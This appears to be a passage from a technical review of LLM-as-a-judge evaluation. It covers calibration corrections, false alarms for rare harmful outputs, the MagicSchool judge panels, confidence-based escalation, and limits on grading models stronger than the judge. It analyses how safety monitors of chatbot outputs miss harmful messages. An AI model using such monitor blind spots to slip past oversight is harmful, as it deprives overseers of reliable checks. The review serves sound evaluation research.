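where J is the old value. Suppose a new model's mistakes are subtler, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The raw score rises to 70%, and the old calibration corrects it only to 67%, when the truth is still 50%. A lower J makes any such mismatch more damaging. Nothing in the new raw scores would reveal the problem. Someone has to label some of the new answers.

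### One calibration for two models

Reusing a calibration is most tempting when a team compares an existing model, whose answers people have already labelled, with a new one. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions served for calibration. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The estimates of its lead, in points with 95% intervals, were:

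| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

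The shared calibration gave the wrong model a large, statistically significant lead. The raw scores had already reversed the order, and the correction made the false lead roughly two to three times as large. When two models share a calibration, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can enlarge a difference but can't change its direction. For Mistral Large, the corrected difference is −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33.

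This happened because the judges graded the two models differently. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 and 0.09 respectively. It may have been right to fail some correct answers, since a model can reach the right option through incomplete reasoning, but those failures still distort a comparison of accuracy.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right with the same total number of labels as the shared calibration, but it overestimated the lead. Its interval excludes the true value with Mistral Large as the judge and only just includes it with Gemma 4 31B. One likely reason is an unlucky draw. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on the third that Fiedler selected. Both judges used the same split, so their similar results aren't independent evidence of a deeper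 fault.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing a calibration. This would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. There, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost tied, but the shared calibration still gave Qwen 2.5 a significant lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing a calibration then saves much less labelling.

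The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large scored both models about 39 points too high. Because the errors were nearly equal, the raw difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6.

Judge errors can also create false differences between groups of human writers. Arawjo averaged six judges' scores on 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. The trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the raw judge scores did (p = 0.0002), because the judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. With 30 human labels per topic, a PPI correction removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time.

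The judges' weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement" and often treat as sufficient to analyse the judge's scores directly. Arawjo's simulations suggest that even better agreement wouldn't make this safe. For graded scores, false findings were most common at a weighted kappa between 0.8 and 0.9. This happens because a judge with little random error but a small bias towards one group produces precise scores, which make the bias look like a real difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

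From the MMLU-Pro results, Fiedler draws seven rules for reporting a judge's scores:

1. Say what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected, and name the method.
2. Treat measuring one model and comparing two as different tasks, since a comparison needs stronger assumptions.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether the models shared it. Sharing needs a justification.
4. Report confidence intervals and the sources of chance variation they include. In a comparison, keep the two models' answers to the same question paired.
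5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. In a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. If J is low or differs between the models, make a weaker claim. Don't pick whichever method gives the most attractive result.

The last rule is the hardest to enforce, because readers can't see the estimates a researcher tried but didn't report. Publishing the raw verdicts and the human labels would let others compute those estimates. Arawjo's checklist adds the judge's exact version and prompt, how the researchers chose the answers to label, how well the human raters agreed, and the effective number of labels.

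### Linear corrections and where they fail

For scores on a scale, a common remedy is to fit a straight line from the judge's scores to the human ones, separately for each quality being graded:

$$\hat h = \alpha a + \beta$$

Here $a$ is the judge's score, $\hat h$ is the predicted human score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from answers that both the judge and humans have graded. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) considered this for automated phone agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*. Human annotators, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 customer service conversations, about half from retail and half from telecoms.

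The researchers conclude that linear corrections are well supported in retail and poorly supported in telecoms. Across ten metrics, the correlation between average human and judge scores was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but 0.30 and 0.59 in telecoms. The telecoms figure for GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance.

The retail result is weaker than it looks. One metric, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error, has much larger values than the others and dominates the calculation. Without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. More importantly, these correlations only show that metrics with high human averages also tend to have high judge averages. To correct safety scores, the judge must give higher scores to the conversations that people rate as safer, and the study didn't measure agreement on individual conversations.

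The telecoms results show several ways a linear correction can fail. One safety metric records how often the agent obtained the customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible action, such as a cancellation. The human average was 0.99 and the judges' averages were about 0.2. Multiplying the judges' scores by five would make the averages match, but it wouldn't help a judge that had misunderstood the rule, which would need a clearer rubric. Singh and colleagues suspect that the judges did misunderstand it. The judges sometimes marked an agent as failing when it had correctly handed a risky request to a human colleague.

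A correction can also stop working when the product changes. Humans and GPT-4.1 both scored the share of an agent's clarifying questions that were necessary. The human score was 2.2 times GPT-4.1's when the agent had no information about the customer, and 4.0 times when it had a description of the customer. Multiplying GPT-4.1's score by 2.2 in the second case would have given only a little over half the human score.

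For some metrics, human scores varied too much between annotators to serve as a target. In one set of telecoms conversations, three annotators put the average number of turns needed to recover from an error at 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A line fitted to one annotator's scores would be badly wrong for another's.

A linear correction can match the average human rating and still give the wrong pass rate. Suppose people give half of the answers a 4 and the other half an 8, while the judge gives every answer a 6. Both average 6, but with a pass mark of 7, people pass half of the answers and the judge passes none. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* measured this effect with real ratings and the same pass mark. A linear correction almost eliminated the error in the average rating, but the share of answers above the pass mark was still off by 11.6 percentage points in the median case and 39.6 in the worst. Calibrating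 the pass-or-fail result directly removed that error too. So did a control that ignored the judge and used only the average of the human labels, so a corrected pass rate can match the human one even if the judge contributed nothing to it.

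## Choosing which cases people should review

A corrected average may show that 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's messages is harmful, but it doesn't identify those messages, and there are too many messages for people to read them all. A judge can narrow the search, but when failures are rare, most of the messages it flags will be harmless, and it may miss some harmful ones.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

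Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 95 of 5,095, or 1.9%. A reviewer would read about 54 flagged messages for each harmful one. With $\pi$ for the share of messages that are harmful (the base rate), $c$ for the share of those that the judge catches and $f$ for its false-alarm rate,

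$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)f}$$

The same judge would have a precision of 66% if 1 message in 100 were harmful. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, catching every harmful message would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 16%.

Rare failures also make the average hard to correct. The judge flags 0.51% of messages, about fifty times the true share of harmful ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula can remove the excess, but only if the team knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Estimating that rate at 0.49% instead of 0.50% would double the corrected share, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Pinterest has this problem when it measures what share of the content users see breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate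 that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. When they tune their judge's prompt, they therefore minimize false alarms while requiring the judge to catch a minimum share of violations.

### Sampling what the judge didn't flag

A team that read all 5,095 flagged messages would find 95 harmful ones, but it could not tell from them whether the judge had missed 5 other harmful messages or 5,000.

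Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises because patients who test positive are much more likely to get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found there imply about 50 in the whole group. The same adjustment gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

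The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the estimated catch rate would have been 77%. With one, it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%.

A random sample of unflagged messages has the same weakness. In the chatbot example, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no harmful messages. But when a sample of $n$ contains no failures, people can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed messages among all the unflagged ones. To show that the judge catches at least half of the harmful messages, people would have to read about 31,000 unflagged messages without finding a harmful one.

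Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents also sample the ones they haven't read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a popular sample size of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unread pile to within 2 percentage points. That margin is far too coarse for measuring failures that occur in 1 of 10,000 cases. Some legal teams keep working until a sample contains no relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that repeating this test until it succeeds makes a team more likely to stop on a lucky sample. A team that rewrites a judge's prompt after each bad sample would have the same problem.

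A better sample draws heavily on suspicious messages but still includes some of the others. Suppose a separate classifier picks out the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged messages, and people read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 985,000. Each harmful message they find counts as 10 in the estimate if it came from the first group and 985 if it came from the second. If most of the judge's misses are in the suspicious group, the estimate becomes much more precise. If the classifier overlooks the same messages as the judge, the estimate is still right on average, but it will vary widely from sample to sample because each harmful message found in the second group adds 985.

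Pinterest draws a weighted sample of all its content every day. Dobi and colleagues report that adding a risk score to the weighting put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset. When the measured violation rate jumps, experts first review the items that contribute most to the estimate.

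### The MagicSchool judges

Some companies reduce false alarms by making the judge less likely to flag anything. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers, did this with 21 judges. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a truncated answer. The flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates live conversations.

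False alarms had swamped those analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the judges had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some, but the flags were clearly a poor guide to which cases needed attention.

The team chose a model for each judge separately and made most of the rubrics more lenient, so that many faults now count only if they are unambiguous or dominate the response. The old rubric on excessive praise, for example, failed a response for three phrases of strong praise in a short span, even if the response also gave the student specific corrections. Under the new rubric, three such phrases are not enough to fail a response.

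The team also introduced panels for 16 of the 21 judges. In a panel, the same model applies the same rubric up to three, four or five times, and flags the response only if every run fails it. The program stops as soon as one run passes the response, so most responses need few requests beyond the first.

Requiring every run in a panel to flag a message reduces false flags that vary from run to run, but it also misses more harmful messages. Suppose each run catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and the runs err independently. Three runs would all flag only about one in 8 million harmless messages, but they would also catch only 86% of harmful ones, and five runs would catch 77%. Real runs of one model aren't independent, so both effects are smaller. If the model misreads a message in the same way every time, a panel makes no difference.

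On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the changes cut the number of flags from 4,002 to 88. Confirmed failures among the flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The improvement is too large to be an artefact, but the exact figures are uncertain because the team checked the early flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The team also chose the settings using the same benchmark it used to report the results.

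Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were truncated or malformed responses, which are easy to recognize. Of the other 58 flags, 13 (22%) were correct. Precision could be lower on live traffic because real failures are rarer there, or higher if ordinary messages cause fewer false alarms than the benchmark's difficult ones.

To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team assembled 570 synthetic cases with flagrant failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. Every judge caught all of its cases. With only 12 cases, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. For the most serious categories, such as student safety, the team had accepted only settings that caught every flagrant case, so the perfect scores in those categories are not independent evidence.

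A bigger problem is that the team removed borderline cases from this set, and judges using the softened rubrics are supposed to pass many borderline cases. The test therefore can't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss. It also can't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to invent. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only severe cases and say that the panel rule would be wrong for live moderation. MagicSchool keeps a record of split panels, but a response that passes its first run never gets a second, so most misses never appear in the record. To find them, people would have to read a sample of unflagged live messages.

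### Is the judge right when it is confident?

People could also spend their time on the verdicts the judge is least sure about. This works only if its confidence is related to its accuracy. A judge has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

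$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts are in band $b$.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The models' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, had calibration errors ranging from 11.8 to 74.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B was right only about 54% of the time when its confidence score was at least 90.

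The researchers also asked each model ten times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. This increased the calibration error for 9 of the 14 models, since a model can repeat the same mistake. That is also a reason not to rely too much on unanimous panels.

The most extreme errors may be exaggerated. Six of the models were less than 50% accurate when choosing between two answers, and Mistral Nemo was only 20% accurate. Random guessing would have done better, so the scoring may have counted something besides wrong choices as errors, such as unusable replies.

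Current judges do much better on the same benchmark. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 93.1% of JudgeBench pairs. Of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, only 2.0% were wrong, but it gave so many of these verdicts that they contained a quarter of its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confident verdicts contained 68% of its errors, so a person who read only its less confident verdicts would have seen fewer than a third of them.

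A judge's confidence can also be useless on a particular task. Li and colleagues asked three judges, including GPT-5.4, whether general answers contained invented facts, with no source to check. The judges matched the human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, close to chance, though their average confidence was 91% to 96%.

Warning judges in the prompt about overconfidence improves their calibration somewhat. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Hsiao told them that they had been consistently overconfident and asked them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. Calibration error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points for GPT-5.4, from 10.2 to 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 13.1 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the improvement came from the warning. The extra instructions slightly lowered the accuracy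 of older models but not of newer ones.

Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. In Hsiao's test, GPT-4o had an error of 8.0 points before the warning, lower than GPT-5.4's. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on general questions and found the same, and its most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Developers could once use the probabilities a model assigned to its possible verdicts instead of asking for its confidence, but Google withdrew these from its Gemini models with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

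A low calibration error also isn't enough to make confidence useful for choosing cases. A judge that reported 80% confidence every time and was right 80% of the time would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check. Wrong verdicts need to have lower confidence than right ones. On JudgeBench, a randomly drawn wrong verdict from GPT-6 Astra has lower confidence than a randomly drawn right one about 91% of the time. For JEV, another of the judges Li and colleagues tested, the figure was 50% on the general answers without sources, which is no better than chance.

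### What escalation costs

An escalation rule accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a better grader. In principle, the threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a review costs $r$, a wrong verdict costs $e$ and the judge is right with probability $q$, a review is worthwhile when $(1-q)e > r$. The threshold is therefore

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

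If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, review is worthwhile when the judge's confidence is below 0.9. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the judge's confidence is accurate. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, the expected cost of accepting one is $10 rather than $2.50, so the rule skips reviews that would save money on average.

Li and colleagues tested escalation from JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text, to GPT-6 Astra. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts and GPT-6 Astra about $12. With a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, JEV passed 31.5% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. Together the two judges were right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

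The savings were smaller on harder work. On the pairs from JudgeBench, JEV escalated 65% and cut the cost by a third. For two other sets of difficult questions, the researchers set a separate threshold for each using 100 labelled pairs. JEV then escalated 74%, and the combination exactly matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at three-quarters of the cost. Thresholds need to be tested like this on the task where they will be used. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold that looked safe on 96 practice pairs lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points.

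Escalating to people costs far more. At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, scoring 31.5% of 1,610 cases would take about 40 hours.

Some rules come with a statistical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human labels. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, then relaxes the threshold for as long as the limit stays below a chosen target. To be 95% sure that fewer than 10% of accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, a team needs at least 29 labelled verdicts with no disagreements. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 299.

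The drawback is that the judge leaves many cases undecided. Jung and colleagues tested 500 labelled pairs of summaries with three now-old models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the judges decided only 55.7% of cases. They met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, in line with the intended 90% of trials. GPT-4 Turbo never met it when it had to decide every case.

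In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) try to settle some of the undecided cases. If the judge's first grade is uncertain, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it abstains only if the second grade is also uncertain. The remaining cases are meant to go to people, but the experiments left them out, so the cost and accuracy of human review are unknown.

These guarantees limit the share of errors among accepted verdicts, so they protect poorly against rare failures. In the example with a million messages, a judge that confidently passed everything would be wrong about only 0.01% of them, so it would meet a 1% limit without catching any harmful messages.

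People need to review some of the verdicts that a system accepts automatically, as well as those it marks as uncertain. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system in which two judges matched merchants to database records and sent 367 uncertain cases for review. The system accepted a verdict of "no match" in another 46 cases where a matching record existed, and reviewing only the uncertain cases would have missed all of these mistakes.

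## Grading models that are stronger than the judge

A system can pass an uncertain verdict to a stronger judge only if one exists, and there may be none when a company releases a model that outperforms all earlier ones. This is also when people most need an evaluation, because nobody has much experience with the model yet. The new model may correctly answer questions that the judge would get wrong, so the judge may mark those answers wrong.

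### When the better model gets the lower score

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a developer uses its answers as the key for grading two stronger models. Both models are right on the same 80 questions. Model A is also right on 5 of the other 20, and model B on 15 of them. On those 20 questions the key is wrong, so a model gets a point for each mistake and nothing for each correct answer:

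| | True score | Matches where the key is right | Matches where the key is wrong | Score under the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses under these conditions. If the judge's accuracy is $x$ and a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the model's score under the key is $x + (1-\theta)$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. A perfect model would score 80, the lowest possible score for any model that is right whenever the judge is right.

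Real models only approximate these conditions. Earlier research on classifiers found that the more accurate of two classifiers is usually right on most of the items the other gets right, along with some that the other gets wrong. But a strong model sometimes fails where a weaker judge succeeds, and on a question with four options the two can choose different wrong answers. This may be why grading MMLU with Llama 3 70B's answer key scrambled the order of the ten leading models without fully reversing it.

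The ranking reverses because the judge and the models share mistakes, not simply because the judge is inaccurate. In a simulation by Dorner and colleagues, an MMLU answer key that was only 60% accurate kept the models in almost exactly the right order because its errors were random. Llama's key was 79% accurate but ordered them much less well. Random errors lower every model's score by about the same proportion, but a model gains points when it makes the same mistakes as the key.

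### Why a correction saves at most half the labels

The number of human labels a correction saves depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of labels can do better than PPI++ (prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight). PPI++ saves at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the labels, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

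Their main theorem limits $\rho^2$ itself. If $r$ is the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the true grade, then

$$0.5 \le r \le \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When a judge grades a model's answers no more accurately than the model answers the questions, correcting the judge's scores reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

An example shows why. Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge grades 90% of them correctly, so it makes 100 errors. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 bad answers and makes all its errors by failing good ones. Even then, it fails 200 answers and half of those verdicts are wrong. In this best case,

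$$\rho^2 = \frac{2\theta - 1}{2\theta}$$

which is 0.44 here and approaches one half as the model nears perfection. In the worst case, the judge passes all 1,000 answers. It still agrees with the true grade 90% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is 0 and the judge saves nothing.

The limit is much tighter in the situation that reverses the ranking, where the model is graded against the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions and is right whenever the judge is. Every wrong answer the model gives then matches the judge's, so the judge marks it correct. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one ninth in this case, so a correction can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 11%.

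The theorem assumes that every grade is a pass or a fail, that people label a random sample, and that the judge grades incorrectly at least as often as the model answers incorrectly. The last assumption fits a judge that answers the same multiple-choice questions as the model, but it may not fit one that only has to check an answer. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three quarters.

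### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings for real models. On MMLU, where each judge's own answers served as the answer key, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often much less than half, and stayed below half even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which of two answers experts would prefer, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it.

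The researchers also tried relaxing the assumptions. When Llama 3.1 405B judged by reporting probabilities instead of verdicts, the savings grew but stayed below half for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. A team can also apply the correction separately to each subject, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in a particular subject, such as chemistry. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving didn't exceed half in any of MMLU's 57 subjects.

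All these models are old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it applies equally to newer pairs.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the last, and a judge usually helps less with this than with scoring one version. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, extends the theory to this case. If $\tau$ is the factor by which a judge multiplies the value of each human label, then

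$$\tau_{\text{comparison}} - 1 = (\tau_{\text{single}} - 1)\,\frac{1-r_H}{1-r_E}$$

where $r_H$ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same tasks and $r_E$ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both versions. Suppose a judge doubles the value of labels for a single version, the most the theorem allows for a judge no better than the model. If $r_H$ is 0.6 and $r_E$ is 0.2, it adds only 50% when comparing two versions. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect.

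Li tested this on 35 AI agents that fix software bugs, using 250 real bug reports. The agents combine different models and settings with the same simple software. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) read each report and the proposed fix, and predicted whether the fix worked. The project's own tests supplied the reference grade. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%. Labelling fewer than ten more tasks would have narrowed it as much.

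The judges also accepted a larger share of the fixes that failed the tests when those fixes came from stronger agents, meaning those that solved more bugs overall. This held even when Li compared fixes for the same bug. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent on the same bugs, the rank correlation between a version's success rate and the judges' false acceptances was 0.94.

This is good evidence that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as agents improve, but the tests are sometimes too narrow and reject fixes that work. If strong agents write more of these fixes, some of the judges' apparent errors are correct verdicts. People haven't yet reviewed the disputed fixes.

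### Is checking easier than answering?

The most natural reply to the theorem is that a judge doesn't need to solve a problem to check a solution. If so, the judge can grade answers correctly more often than the model answers questions correctly, and the limit of one half no longer applies.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared how well models write and check solutions to recent olympiad mathematics problems, mostly proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours in total marking the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. A step counted as correct only if the solution justified it and it didn't rest on an earlier mistake. Each model then checked its own solutions without seeing the marks. On nearly all the problems, a model checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

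This is a low bar, because a checker that approves every step is right as often as the steps are correct. Several weaker models came close to approving everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of incorrect ones, and that Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44%. GPT-5 did much better, with accuracies on correct and incorrect steps that averaged 87%. Its $\rho^2$ for all 1,860 steps works out to between 0.52 and 0.56, so even GPT-5, the best checker in the study, could have saved only slightly more than half the human labels.

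Among the 23 general-purpose models in the study, those better at solving hard problems were generally also better checkers. Checking may be easier than solving, but it seems to require some of the same skill.

A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to find. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o screened other models' answers, the improvement was greatest for weak to medium models, partly because a strong model makes fewer mistakes for a checker to remove.

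More reasoning can partly make up for a judge's weakness. Pandit and colleagues scored models on checking proofs, using a measure that is low if they miss errors or reject correct steps. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, increased its score from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks hardly helped a smaller version of the model, perhaps because checking a proof requires following each step from the last.

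### Reference answers from experts

An expert can supply the knowledge that the judge lacks by writing a reference answer. The judge then doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, which is why even the very small model that Chandak and colleagues tested could grade mathematics well. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models with a reference could accurately grade answers even to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

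A reference answer can also help grade every later model on the same question, whereas a human label grades only one answer from one model. The theorem is only about the number of human labels, so it doesn't limit the effort saved by reusing references.

The approach works only if the judge accepts the reference when it believes something else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. An answer that matched the new reference should have passed. In one test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On science questions, accuracy changed as follows:

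| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with an answer the judge already treated as correct, so the judges probably failed because the original reference conflicted with what they treated as correct. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

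The same conflict would arise if an expert's correct reference contradicted the judge's own wrong answer. This case matters most when the model being graded is stronger than the judge. The random replacements exaggerate the risk because many were absurd, and an expert's answer rarely would be. With plausible wrong answers as the reference, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions and GPT-5 lost 1.3. The results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen suggest that judges that reason before answering follow references much better. A team can check its own judge with little effort by swapping a few references.

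### Showing the judge the evidence

Many tasks have no single reference answer, but a judge can often check the response against a source, which reduces how much it has to know. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one gave a price range per square foot.

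Access to the source documents affected accuracy more than the choice of judge did. Kumar and colleagues had three models check whether source documents supported a set of claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The cheapest judge with the documents beat the most expensive judge without them, even though the latter cost at least ten times as much.

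Formulas by Dorner and colleagues convert this into the share of human labels a judge could save. If half the claims were sound, the best judge without the source could save between 3% and 17% of the labels, and the best judge with it between 35% and 59%. The source therefore makes the judge far more useful, but people would still have to supply at least 41% of the labels.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the original article raised its precision on news summaries (the share of its complaints that are right), but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge shown one of them may treat any difference from it as a mistake. References did help on questions with a single answer.

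A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but someone has to choose the right passages. Supplying a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

These results are more convincing as measurements than as evidence for the paper's broader theory, which borrows from the study of thermostats and other regulators. The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set.

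### Judges that run their own checks

A judge sometimes needs evidence that no document contains. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a booking, for example, the judge can confirm this only by checking the booking database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that can query such a database, run code or search for a medical guideline before reaching a verdict. These judges don't have to rely on what they learned in training, and they may be less likely to reject a valid new method because it is unfamiliar.

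The evidence that judges grade better when they can look things up is mixed. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mainly test preferences between answers, where there may be little to look up, so they aren't a good test of whether a judge can find missing facts.

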